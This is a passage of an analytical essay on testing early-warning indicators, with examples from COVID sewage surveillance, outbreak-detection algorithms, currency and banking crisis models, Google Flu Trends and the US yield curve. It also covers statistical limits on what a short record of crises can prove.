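Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023), in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*, tested alarms instead of forecasts. They dated an outbreak from the first week when they were 95 per cent sure that each infected person was infecting more than one other on average. They tested the system on 367 outbreaks in 97 counties, none of which had been used to train it. An alarm counted as an early warning if it came up to six weeks before the outbreak began.

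A system that combined many sources gave early warning of 254 outbreaks (69 per cent) and raised 110 false alarms. By comparison, a simple rule that sounds an alarm whenever cases rise from one week to the next gave early warning of 337 outbreaks (92 per cent), but with 617 false alarms.

A six-week window favours any rule that goes off often. An alarm that went off at random in a third of all weeks would have a 91 per cent chance of going off at least once in the six weeks before an outbreak. In more than three quarters of those cases, the first alarm would come four to six weeks ahead. The simple rule gave 68 per cent of its early warnings that far ahead, so its long lead times are weak evidence that it can predict outbreaks. The combined system went off much less often, so its results are more convincing. But its most common lead was six weeks, the longest the window allowed, so some of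 those alarms may also have been coincidences.

### Sewage and sequencing

People with COVID-19 shed the virus into sewage whether or not they take a test, so sewage should give earlier warning than case counts. This lead depends largely on how quickly doctors find and report cases. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond*, a survey of the research, puts the usual lead at one day to two weeks around peak times. It also notes that the lead shortened as countries improved their testing and reporting, which made case counts available sooner.

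Recent studies still report very different lead times. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* (2025) found that reported cases lagged virus levels in sewage by 0 to 17 days. It describes the 17 days as a valuable period for an early response, but the relationship was strongest at a lag of zero, which the study attributes to quick access to health care in cities. A health department that planned for 17 days' warning would be relying on the most favourable figure in the range.

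*Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* (2026) found that the association between virus levels in sewage and COVID-19 cases was strongest at a lag of ten days. That result comes from one of the two viral genes measured, and the other had no significant association with cases at most lags. To reduce noise, the study compared the sewage with a seven-day average of cases. If that average covers the preceding week, it runs about three days behind the daily counts, which adds about three days to the apparent warning time.

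*Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* (2025) reports that virus levels in sewage peaked an average of 5.2 days before reported cases. The lead was 4.25 days for hospital admissions and 6 days for intensive care. The shorter lead for admissions than for cases is odd, since people usually fall ill and take a test before they need a hospital bed, but delays in case reporting may explain it. The lead at the peak is of limited use for catching an outbreak early, because growth is over by then and nobody can recognise a peak until levels have fallen for several days.

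Sewage can become a lagging indicator when an outbreak is declining, because people keep shedding the virus for some time after infection. A health department that waited for the virus to disappear from sewage before lifting restrictions could keep them in place too long.

Sewage monitoring may be most useful where few people take tests. *Influence of Sampling Strategies and Disease Prevalence on SARS-CoV-2 Detection Dynamics* (2026) found that peaks of the virus in Malaysian sewage in 2023 typically still came before increases in reported cases, although case reporting had fallen sharply. But scarce testing also makes the warning time harder to measure, because it leaves a poor record of when infections rose.

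Sequencing the virus's genetic material in sewage can also reveal a new variant. *Wastewater genomic surveillance identifies the emergence of the SARS-CoV-2 JN.1 lineage* (2026) followed three large urban centres in Gujarat, India, from January 2023 to July 2024. Virus levels in the sewage rose before or at the same time as reported cases, and the two had a correlation of 0.90. This shows that they moved together, but it doesn't give a lead time for the variant. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the date the laboratory reported the variant in sewage with the date doctors reported it in a patient. The lead would probably be longest where hospitals sequence samples from few patients.

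### The 7-1-7 target

An earlier signal helps little if the steps after it are slow. The 7-1-7 target, which former CDC director Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet* in 2021, sets a time limit for each stage. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the public health authorities within one day of detecting it. The authorities then have seven days to complete a set of early response actions, such as starting an investigation, confirming the disease in a laboratory and arranging treatment.

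Because each stage has its own limit, a health ministry can check where the response to an outbreak lost time. A sewage alarm could speed up detection, but it wouldn't help a district office that lacked the staff to investigate.

A review of past outbreaks will probably make detection look better than it is, because outbreaks that nobody noticed aren't in the record. The date of emergence is also uncertain, since investigators have to reconstruct it afterwards. Some diseases can also do much more harm in 15 days than others. By the time the early response is complete, an outbreak that just meets all three limits will have doubled if cases double every 15 days, but grown 32-fold if they double every three days.

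## Testing an indicator on events it was not built from

Researchers usually know how past crises turned out when they choose an indicator, its threshold and its warning window, so a high score on those crises may partly reflect those choices. An out-of-sample test checks the indicator against events or periods that researchers did not use to build it. But researchers apply the term to tests that vary widely in strictness, and in most of them some knowledge of the outcome still influences the result.

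### Five tests, from the weakest to the strictest

The easiest test is to set aside some quarters at random, say a fifth, estimate the model on the rest and score it on those set aside. But neighbouring quarters look alike. Of the 12 quarters before a Spanish banking crisis, nine or ten will typically stay in the data used for estimation. A flexible model can then classify the other two or three correctly because they resemble those nine or ten, without capturing anything about crises in general.

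Holding out whole countries prevents that leak. Osband and Van Rijckeghem (2000), in *Safety from Currency Crashes*, looked for "safety zones", meaning economic conditions under which no emerging market had suffered a currency crash within a year. For example, if no crash had followed a month when reserves exceeded three times short-term debt, they classed all such months as safe. Their data covered 31 emerging markets from 1985 to 1998, with 54 crashes, and the zones covered 47 per cent of the calm months. They then tested the zones on industrial countries and on Brazil's devaluation of January 1999, and report that the model did well.

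When a crisis hits many countries at once, holding out one country does not make the test fully independent. Most of the crises that Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann used to compare their banking indicators, for example, date from 2008. If an analyst holds out Spain, the model can still learn from Ireland and the United States what the world economy looked like just before that crisis.

A recursive forecast uses only data from before the period being forecast. To forecast 2005, the analyst estimates the model on data up to 2004, records the forecast, adds a year of data and repeats. If the model predicts crises within 24 months, the analyst also has to leave out the latest 24 months of data, because it is not yet known whether a crisis will follow those observations within that time. Someone forecasting in April 1997 could therefore set thresholds only on data up to April 1995.

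Data processing can also introduce later information into a test, which is why the trend behind the credit gap has to be one-sided. Osband and Van Rijckeghem note that when the trend is fitted to the whole history of output, most South-East Asian economies appear to have been overheating before 1997, but only because low output after the crisis lowered the trend. They call such results "postdictions". They also refuse to fill in monthly values between annual figures, since a value for June would then depend partly on the following December. Instead, they use the last figure available, with a lag of three months for quarterly data and 12 months for annual data.

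Even the list of events can depend on data from after those events. Edison dates a currency crisis to any month in which an index of pressure on the currency is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the country's average. With data up to April 1995, this method finds five crises in Malaysia. When the data extend to 1999, the 1997 collapse raises both the average and the standard deviation so much that none of those five still qualifies, and only 1997 counts as a crisis.

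A stricter test uses real-time data, the figures available on the day of the decision. Many researchers instead use "quasi real-time" data, which are today's revised figures delayed by the usual publication lag. These data account for the delay in publication but not for errors in the original figures that were later corrected.

The last way that knowledge of later events can leak into a test is through the researcher's hindsight. A researcher who uses only the figures available in 2006 still knows that a financial crisis followed in 2008, and chooses variables accordingly. Only a forecast published in advance rules this out. This is also the slowest test, since it requires waiting for the outcome, and publishing the forecast can change that outcome. Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, note that a government may prevent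 a crisis by acting on a warning, while frightened investors may bring one about.

### Currency-crisis models and the Asian crisis

Between the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997, economists proposed several models of currency crises. The Asian crisis was therefore an unusually good opportunity to test them strictly. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how well three of the models would have served someone using them in late 1996. One was a system whose final version Kaminsky and colleagues published in 1998.

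Berg and Pattillo set the system's thresholds on data up to April 1995 and applied them to data from 23 countries for the next 20 months. They combined the indicators into a single probability of a crisis within 24 months and counted any probability above 25 per cent as an alarm.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

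Counted by month, the hit rate was 25 per cent and the false-alarm rate 15 per cent, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.61. The best single indicator, the real exchange rate, had a ratio of 0.25 on the data used to build the system. A crisis followed 37 per cent of the 83 months with an alarm and 24 per cent of the months without one. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the system gave six alarms, of which five were right, but it missed 117 of the 122 months before a crisis.

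Berg and Pattillo conclude that the system did better than guesswork. A standard statistical test supports this conclusion, but less strongly than it appears to, because months from the same country are not independent. Each country supplies at most 20 months, so the 122 pre-crisis months could come from as few as seven countries.

The system was somewhat better at ranking countries by how badly the 1997 crisis would affect them, and its probabilities explained 28 per cent of the variation in the ranking. But it gave Brazil and the Philippines a risk above 30 per cent throughout 1996, and Thailand and Indonesia less than 17 per cent. Thailand's devaluation in July 1997 began the crisis, and Indonesia had one of the worst collapses.

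Edison rebuilt the system with more countries and indicators, again setting the thresholds on data up to April 1995. Her version did better on Thailand, where six indicators gave signals in May and June 1997. The warning was real but left almost no time to act. Few indicators gave signals in Indonesia. In December 1996 her highest probabilities were for Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Colombia, all of which later had a crisis or persistent financial difficulties. But trouble was common in emerging markets in those years, and "persistent difficulties" is a looser standard than the crisis the system was designed to predict.

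The other two models did worse. Frankel and Rose had estimated theirs on annual data for more than 100 developing countries. Under the model's definition of a crisis, Asia had none in 1997, because the devaluations came too late in the year to change the annual figures much. Its forecasts explained 11 per cent of the variation in how far currencies fell, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

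Sachs, Tornell and Velasco built an equation to explain which countries suffered most after Mexico's devaluation, and it accounted for 69 per cent of the variation among 20 countries in 1995. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to 1997, the best of several versions accounted for 5 per cent. The equation was fragile even for 1995, since adding three countries and using revised data had already cut the figure from 69 to 44 per cent.

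Tornell then published a modified version that, when estimated only on the crisis of 1994–95, appeared to predict the 1997 crisis well. This was formally an out-of-sample test, but Tornell chose the modifications after 1997, when he could see which ones would help. Berg and Pattillo report that the economists Bussière and Mulder tried the modified model on the crises of 1998, which had not influenced its design, and found that it performed poorly.

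The same caution applies to a simple five-variable model that the IMF later described to general readers in *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* (Berg and Pattillo, 2000). The model gives fairly high warnings for Korea, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia before 1997. Most of the warning for Korea and Indonesia comes from the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves, which economists had taken up largely because of the Asian crisis. The ratio may well be a good indicator, but testing it on that same crisis can't confirm this.

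In 1999, IMF staff began tracking several models as events unfolded, which comes closest to the strictest test. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, describe the results as mixed. One long-horizon model beat guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. It was unclear from the data whether another long-horizon model worked, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did badly. The ratings may have been easy to beat, since the first warning any rating agency gave about an affected country before the Asian crisis was a negative outlook for Thailand in February 1997, five months before the devaluation.

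### What revisions do to a warning

Before running any tests, Berg and Pattillo tried to reproduce the published results of Kaminsky and colleagues, using the same countries, years and definitions. They could not match 14 of the 76 crisis dates, and four of the 12 indicators that had looked useful no longer did. They suspect that small revisions to the IMF's statistics and differences in how each team corrected data errors explain part of the discrepancy.

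Boonman and colleagues estimated two warning systems, one using thresholds and the other logistic regression, on data from 1990 to 2009 for eight countries in Latin America and in central and eastern Europe. They then used the systems to predict crises from 2010 to 2014. Both gave worse warnings with early estimates of the indicators than with the latest revised figures. In one example, forecasters a year ahead put the 2012 value of a series at 4.5. They cut the forecast to 0.2 during 2012, the first official figure was −2.3, and by 2015 it had been revised to −6.9. An alarm set to go off below zero would not have done so until after 2012 had ended.

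The usual doubt about the credit-to-GDP gap concerns its trend. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, compared the US gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap as calculated later. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. Most came from changes in the estimated trend, and only a small part came from corrections to the credit and GDP data.

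This objection is serious if the gap is used to measure excess credit. It matters less if the gap is used to warn of crises, because Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested the real-time version against later crises and found that it warned of them well. But their evidence pools many countries, so an official in one country who sees a gap of 10, just over the threshold, still has reason to wonder whether it will be revised to 4.

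### Looking for causes of the 2008 crisis

After the 2008 crisis, many economists blamed it on causes such as house-price bubbles, weak regulation and reckless lending. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) checked whether these causes could explain which countries suffered most. They measured the severity of the crisis in 107 countries by combining changes in GDP, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates during 2008. They then tested more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier.

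Of the 60 candidate indicators, only the size of the preceding rise in share prices robustly predicted severity. Rises in house prices and the quality of regulation did not. About three of the 60 would pass a 5 per cent test by chance, so even this result deserves some suspicion.

This was easier than forecasting, because Rose and Spiegel knew that a crisis had happened and when, and could fit the model to the outcome. They therefore concluded that a system that also has to predict the date has poor prospects. They suggested that the causes may have differed between countries, or that a shock from abroad may have hit countries regardless of their own weaknesses.

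Rose and Spiegel (2009) tested whether countries with close ties to the United States suffered more, as they should have if the shock spread from there. Their companion paper, subtitled *International Linkages and American Exposure*, found no sign of this. If anything, exposed countries seemed to do slightly better. Their later update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011), used several measures of the severity of the 2008–09 recession and several groups of countries. Richer countries seemed to fare worse and countries with current-account surpluses somewhat better, but few indicators were clear and reliable.

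Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Predictable Financial Crises*. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and marked the years in which credit growth over the previous three years was in the top fifth of all observations and asset price growth was in the top third. A financial crisis began within three years in about 40 per cent of these cases, compared with about 7 per cent when neither credit nor prices had grown fast.

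The two results conflict less than they seem to. Greenwood and colleagues studied when crises begin, using more than 60 years of data that covered many separate booms. Rose and Spiegel compared countries within a single year, when nearly every rich country was in trouble, and their measure of severity included recessions and falling share prices in countries whose banks survived. A country with no credit boom could rank as severely hit because its exports collapsed. An indicator of domestic booms can therefore be good at predicting when crises begin but poor at predicting which countries a widespread crisis will hit hardest.

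The 40 per cent figure still comes from the history that Greenwood and colleagues used to set their cut-offs, so it probably makes the rule look slightly better than it is. *Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2019) provides better evidence that 2008 was partly predictable. Using recursive forecasts, it found that a conventional logistic regression estimated only on earlier data would have warned of the crisis in many advanced economies. The main predictors were credit expansion, asset-price booms and external imbalances. However, researchers chose those variables after the crisis, with it in mind.

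### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of an indicator that passed a test on held-out data and then failed in use. It was designed to estimate how much influenza-like illness U.S. doctors were seeing, one to two weeks before the CDC could report it.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They counted how often Americans had typed each of the 50 million most common search queries, week by week, from 2003. For each query, they measured how well its share of all searches matched the CDC's figures on doctor visits in nine regions. They ranked the queries by average match, then combined them one at a time from the top. The fit was best with the top 45, so they kept those. A single equation linked the combined share of searches to the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness.

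No one chose the queries for their meaning, so a query unrelated to flu could match by coincidence. For example, "high school basketball" was among the 100 best matches because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, though it fell outside the top 45.

The team then tested the finished model on 42 weeks of data, up to May 2008, that they had not used to fit it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But these weeks contained one more winter much like the earlier ones, so the test could not distinguish a model that detected flu from one that partly detected winter. Correlation also does not reflect errors of scale, and would have been just as high if every estimate had been doubled.

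Flu Trends badly underestimated the first wave of H1N1, a new strain of influenza that appeared in the spring of 2009, when flu is normally fading. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States during the 2009 Influenza Virus A (H1N1) Pandemic*, put the correlation for that wave at 0.29. People were searching differently, especially for the complications of flu. In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries. The new model had a correlation of 0.95 for the same wave, but Google had used that wave to build it.

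Flu Trends later erred in the opposite direction. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues showed that it had overestimated doctor visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure.

Lazer and colleagues gave two main explanations. First, with 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points to match (128 weeks in nine regions), some queries were bound to fit by chance. Second, Google had kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough and fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. News coverage probably added to the effect, and Google blamed the intense reporting that winter.

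A much simpler forecast, based only on CDC figures from two weeks or more earlier, had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. The searches therefore contained information that the official figures lacked, but Google had used them as a substitute for those figures when they worked better as a supplement.

Later models followed that advice. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) combined search data with a year of past CDC reports. They re-estimated the model every week on the previous two years of data, so a query that stopped tracking flu would soon lose its weight. In a retrospective test that included the 2009 pandemic, the model was more accurate than Flu Trends. This method corrects slow drift, and it corrects a steady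 overestimate within weeks. It can't do much about a sudden change in how people search, because the model needs a few weeks of official figures to adjust. Google added CDC data to its own model in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### The American yield curve after 2022

The yield curve has a longer record as a published warning. It compares interest rates on government bonds of different maturities. Investors usually demand a higher rate to lend for ten years than for a few months. When they expect the central bank to cut rates, often because they foresee a weaker economy, the ten-year rate can fall below the short-term rate. This is called an inverted yield curve.

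Bauer and Mertens (2018), at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reviewed the American record since 1955 in *Economic Forecasts with the Yield Curve*. The yield curve had inverted six to 24 months before each of the nine recessions, with only one false alarm, in the mid-1960s. It inverted again in 2019, and a recession began in February 2020. This counts as a correct warning, although no one thinks bond investors foresaw the pandemic that caused the recession.

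The ten-year US Treasury rate fell below the two-year rate in July 2022 and below the three-month rate that October. Both inversions were exceptionally long, lasting until the second half of 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses the gap between the ten-year and three-month rates to publish a recession probability for 12 months ahead. The probability for May 2024 reached about 70 per cent.

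No recession came within the 24-month window, which ran from October 2022 to October 2024. American output grew in every quarter from the middle of 2022 to the end of 2024. A recession that began after the window closed would not make the alarm correct. The American bank failures of March 2023 don't make it correct either, because the New York model predicts recessions. Restarting the window in 2025, when the ten-year rate again fell below the three-month rate for short spells, would not be a fair test, because a window that restarts with each new dip will eventually include a recession.

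The yield curve can still be useful after one failure. A forecast of 70 per cent should be wrong three times in ten, and adding the last two episodes to Bauer and Mertens's count gives ten correct alarms out of 12. But the failure is a reason to trust an inversion less than many commentators did. They treated it as close to certain proof of a coming recession, based on about ten events in one country. With so few events, even a perfect record is compatible with a true success rate well below 90 per cent.

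### When machine learning does better

Studies disagree about whether random forests and other flexible models predict banking crises better than logistic regression. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies test the models.

Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, used annual data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. In their main comparison, the best model was a type of random forest with an AUC of about 0.87, compared with about 0.82 for logistic regression. They used cross-validation, which involves dividing the data into parts and testing the model on each part after estimating it on the others. A model tested on the 1920s may therefore have been estimated partly on data from the 1990s, and one tested on a country in 2008 may have been estimated partly on data from neighbouring countries in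 the same year.

Beutel and colleagues, by contrast, found that their machine-learning models fitted past crises extremely well but did worse than logistic regression in recursive forecasts. The result held when they changed the measure of performance, the definition of a crisis, the variables and the length of the sample. In a recursive forecast of 2008, a model cannot be trained on any other country's experience of 2008, and this hurts a flexible model more than a simple one. A random forest can learn that crises occur at a particular combination of world credit growth and interest rates, but this doesn't help it predict a later crisis that looks different from the worldwide crisis it was trained on.

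Test design doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because machine learning also mostly did better when Bluwstein and colleagues ran a forecasting experiment that trained models only on earlier data. Their data go back almost 150 years, while Beutel and colleagues had about 45 years of data. A random forest needs several examples of a combination of conditions to learn anything reliable from it, and a short sample dominated by one worldwide crisis contains few such examples. The result of Beutel and colleagues is probably the better guide for a central bank with a few decades of data.

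There is more data on market stress than on banking crises. In the BIS working paper *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) built daily indices of stress in the American markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. The indices combine measures such as volatility and the difference between buying and selling prices. To keep later information out, they recalculated the weights of these measures each month using only data up to that point.

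They tried to forecast the whole range of possible stress three to 12 months ahead, especially its upper end. They used quantile loss to score forecasts of the 90th percentile, the level that stress should exceed only one time in ten. The loss is 0.9 if stress turns out one point above the forecast, but only 0.1 if it turns out one point below. A forecaster therefore does best by naming a level that stress exceeds a tenth of the time.

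A regression with 44 predictors fitted the past better than a simple model that used only the index's own history. On new data, the regression did worse than the simple model at longer horizons. For government bonds at 12 months, its loss was 18 per cent higher. The random forest, a more flexible method, handled the many predictors better than the regression did. It beat the simple model by up to 27 per cent, with the largest gain for severe foreign-exchange stress three months ahead.

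That success doesn't carry over to banking crises. A stress index has a value every day, so a model can learn from mild episodes as well as severe ones, and it can use the index's recent level. Even so, data that start in 2003 include few independent episodes of extreme stress, and the largest occurred during the financial crisis and the pandemic. The best figure from three markets and several horizons is also likely to look better than a typical one.

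Another BIS working paper, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (2025), uses a neural network to forecast the difference between the price of changing euros into yen directly and the price of doing so through dollars. The two prices are normally the same, and any difference disappears within seconds, so a lasting one is a sign that markets are not working properly. The network uses more than 100 daily indicators to forecast the average difference 60 business days ahead. It also shows which indicators it weighted most heavily that day, and a language model then searches recent news about them.

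The test covered 2021 to 2024, years that were not used to train the network. The network flagged several episodes that its developers later linked to real events, including the strains among banks in March 2023. A lead of sixty business days, or about three months, would be useful to a supervisor. But linking alarms to events afterwards is a lenient way to score them, since almost any alarm can be matched to something in the financial news. Fixing a list of events beforehand would make it possible to count misses and false alarms.

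In the paper's case studies, the news searches found discussion of the relevant risks days before the turbulence. But a language model trained on text from after March 2023 may already contain information about which banks failed and why, and restricting its search to older articles would not remove that information. A fair retrospective test would need a model whose training data end before the episode. Alternatively, the developers could publish the system's alarms from now on and compare them with later events.

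## Testing when past events are few or absent

Some events are too rare to provide a proper test of an indicator. Most countries have had no more than two banking crises since good records began, and other events, such as the arrival of advanced AI, have not happened at all. A short record still narrows the range of plausible values for an indicator's true hit rate, but the range remains so wide that analysts also look for substitutes for the missing events.

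### What a short record proves

The British credit gap gave an alarm before both British crises, a hit rate of 100 per cent, but a much worse indicator could have done the same by luck. If an indicator catches each crisis with probability h, and the crises are independent, it catches both with probability h². When h is 16 per cent, that probability is about 2.5 per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval excludes any true hit rate that would produce a result this good less than 2.5 per cent of the time, so here it runs from 16 to 100 per cent.

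| Crises caught | Hit rate | 95 per cent interval for the true hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 16–100% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48–100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 61–92% |

A country that has a crisis every 30 years would take 300 years to have the ten crises in the third row. The last row shows the credit gap's record in Aldasoro and colleagues' largest sample. Its interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if the 30 crises were independent.

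Having so few crises also makes it hard to rank indicators. If another indicator had detected only one of the two British crises, its interval would run from 1 to 99 per cent, so the record would give almost no reason to prefer the credit gap.

Similar reasoning gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has never happened. If the event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a rough upper limit. Thirty years without a banking crisis are compatible with a risk of nearly 10 per cent a year, or a 63 per cent chance of at least one crisis in the next ten years.

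The limit applies to false alarms too. An indicator that gave no signal in ten separate calm periods could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 26 per cent (3/n is slightly too high with so few trials). Forty calm quarters in a row would not count as 40 trials for a slow-moving indicator. The limit also holds only if conditions stay the same, so thirty quiet years under one set of banking rules put no limit on the risk under another.

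### One global crisis in 30 countries

Pooling countries provides more crises to test an indicator on, but this helps much less if the crises all happened at the same time. Suppose an indicator has nothing to do with banks and gives an alarm in every country at once, in a third of all years. If a global crisis strikes 30 countries, the indicator has a one-in-three chance of having given an alarm before all 30 crises. If the 30 crises had happened at unrelated times, that chance would be about one in 200 trillion.

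Most indicators differ somewhat between countries, so a global crisis is worth more than one test but fewer than 30. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent tests is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between the results in any two countries. With 30 countries and a correlation of 0.1, the crisis is worth about eight independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, it is worth two.

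Comparing the countries that a global crisis hit with those it didn't can still show whether an indicator identifies vulnerable countries. But it provides little evidence of whether the indicator would have given an alarm at the right time. To test timing, adding ten years of data that include a separate crisis is more useful than adding ten countries to the data on 2008.

### Simulated outbreaks

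When there are too few past outbreaks to test an early-warning system, epidemiologists can simulate them. They take a series of real or computer-generated case counts, add extra cases over some days or weeks, and check whether the alarm goes off. They know exactly when each simulated outbreak began and how large it was, and they can produce as many as they like.

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 algorithms on 231,000 simulated series of weekly counts. Each series covered 12 years, and the algorithms had to find an outbreak in the last 49 weeks. Most series also had four outbreaks in the earlier years, which could distort the baseline. The table shows five of the algorithms.

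| Algorithm | False-alarm rate (weeks) | Outbreaks detected | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal negative binomial regression | 0.7% | 44.8% | 68.4% |
| Farrington Flexible | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| C1 | 6.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| Bayes 2, a Bayesian forecast | 9.4% | 80.8% | 25.0% |
| CUSUM with a regression baseline | 44.2% | 84.4% | 9.9% |

Bédubourg and Le Strat conclude that no single algorithm was reliable enough to monitor a large surveillance system. The algorithms with few false alarms missed more than half of the outbreaks, and those that detected the most outbreaks would have raised more alarms than epidemiologists could check.

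The CUSUM's detection rate is also less impressive than it looks. The outbreaks lasted about three weeks on average, so an alarm that went off at random in 44 per cent of weeks would have caught around 80 per cent of them. The poor performance is partly due to Bédubourg and Le Strat's use of recommended or default settings, which left some algorithms with 60 times as many false alarms as others.

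The last column of the table reflects test data in which about 6 per cent of weeks had an outbreak. If 1 per cent of weeks had one, only about 17 per cent of Farrington Flexible's alarms would be right.

Noufaily and colleagues simulated 16 types of daily series to represent the more than 12,000 that Public Health England analysed each day. They compared Farrington Flexible, the CDC's methods and RAMMIE, a regression that Public Health England had built for daily counts and that includes terms for the month, the weekday and public holidays. Among the methods with false-alarm rates below 10 per cent, Farrington Flexible had the lowest rate and gave an alarm on the largest share of outbreak days. RAMMIE was more likely to detect an outbreak at all, and typically did so two to three days earlier.

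RAMMIE's earlier detection came with more false alarms. Its average false-alarm rate was 4.7 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for Farrington Flexible. Across 12,000 series, these rates would mean about 560 false alarms a day instead of 230. Some of RAMMIE's lead also arose because Farrington Flexible used seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise. A version designed for daily counts might close part of the gap. Some of RAMMIE's false alarms may have been reasonable, because its rate was especially high in series with an added seasonal wave, such as influenza, which the scoring did not count as an outbreak to detect.

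Another study, *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms*, tested three methods by inserting 7,088 simulated outbreaks into real Chinese records of eight diseases, including measles and dysentery. The moving percentile method ranks today's count against counts from the same time of year in the three previous years. With false-alarm rates of 5 to 6 per cent, it detected 69.7 per cent of outbreaks, compared with 58.7 per cent for a CUSUM and 56.0 per cent for a weighted moving average. Its average delay was 1.65 days, compared with about 2.5 days for the other two.

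The similar false-alarm rates make this a fairer comparison, but the 7,088 outbreaks are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The researchers took the daily pattern of cases from one published outbreak of each disease, so the outbreaks follow only eight patterns. All three methods also used the same seasonal baseline, which suits the percentile method, whereas users of a moving average often compare it with the past few weeks.

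Jackson and colleagues also added outbreaks shaped like five historical ones to real counts, and allowed only one alarm per 100 days. The best of their six methods, a regression with terms for the weekday and month, detected 54 per cent of outbreaks, while C1 detected 34 per cent. When visits for influenza-like illness rose for a single day by 35, double the average, the regression detected the surge 84 per cent of the time. When they rose by 20, it did so less than half the time. The methods were therefore best at detecting surges that a doctor or an epidemiologist looking at a chart would probably have spotted anyway.

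### What a simulated outbreak cannot test

A rule may perform better in a simulation that shares its assumptions. Bédubourg and Le Strat generated their counts from a negative binomial distribution with a trend and a seasonal cycle. The algorithm with the fewest false alarms was a negative binomial regression with the same trend and cycle. This result is some evidence in the algorithm's favour, but counts of real diseases don't follow its equation.

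Using real counts avoids this problem, but an alarm that looks false may then be right, because real records can hide unidentified outbreaks.

The added cases are artificial in both designs. Jackson and colleagues modelled the extra hospital visits directly, without modelling the steps from infection to illness to seeking care. A frightening news story can send healthy people to hospital, and an overwhelmed hospital may stop sending its daily list. Google Flu Trends failed during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic because people searched differently, and a test that added flu searches of the usual kind would not have revealed that weakness.

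Failure in a simulation is therefore more informative than success. A rule that misses a large, clean surge in tidy data will probably miss it in messy data as well, whereas catching the surge shows only that the rule works if the next outbreak resembles the simulated ones.

Simulation is less useful in banking because economists don't know how a future crisis will develop. If they simulate a credit boom before every crisis, the credit gap will pass the test, but only because they assumed that booms precede crises.

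### Critical slowing down

Another approach needs no past events, only a detailed record of the system as it changes. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the theory behind it. Many systems, from lakes to financial markets, may have tipping points, where a small change in conditions causes a large, sudden shift. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down.

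Nobody can safely disturb an economy just to time its recovery, but ordinary shocks disturb it constantly and leave traces in the data. Scheffer and colleagues show this with a first-order autoregressive model, in which each value depends on the one before:

yₙ₊₁ = a × yₙ + σ × εₙ

Here y is the system's distance from its normal state, a is the share of that distance that remains after one period, ε is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the shocks. The slower the recovery, the closer a is to 1. In this model, a is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next.

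If the variance of y settles at a constant V, it must satisfy V = a²V + σ², because part of the old variance survives each period and the new shock adds σ². Therefore

V = σ² / (1 − a²)

With a = 0.5, the variance is 1.33σ², and 3 per cent of a shock remains after five periods. With a = 0.9, the variance is 5.26σ², and 59 per cent remains. The variance is nearly four times as large, although the shocks are the same size. As a approaches 1, the variance grows without limit.

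An analyst looking for this pattern removes any slow trend from the data, calculates the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window, and checks whether both are rising. A rise in variance alone is ambiguous, because shocks twice as large would quadruple it without any slowing.

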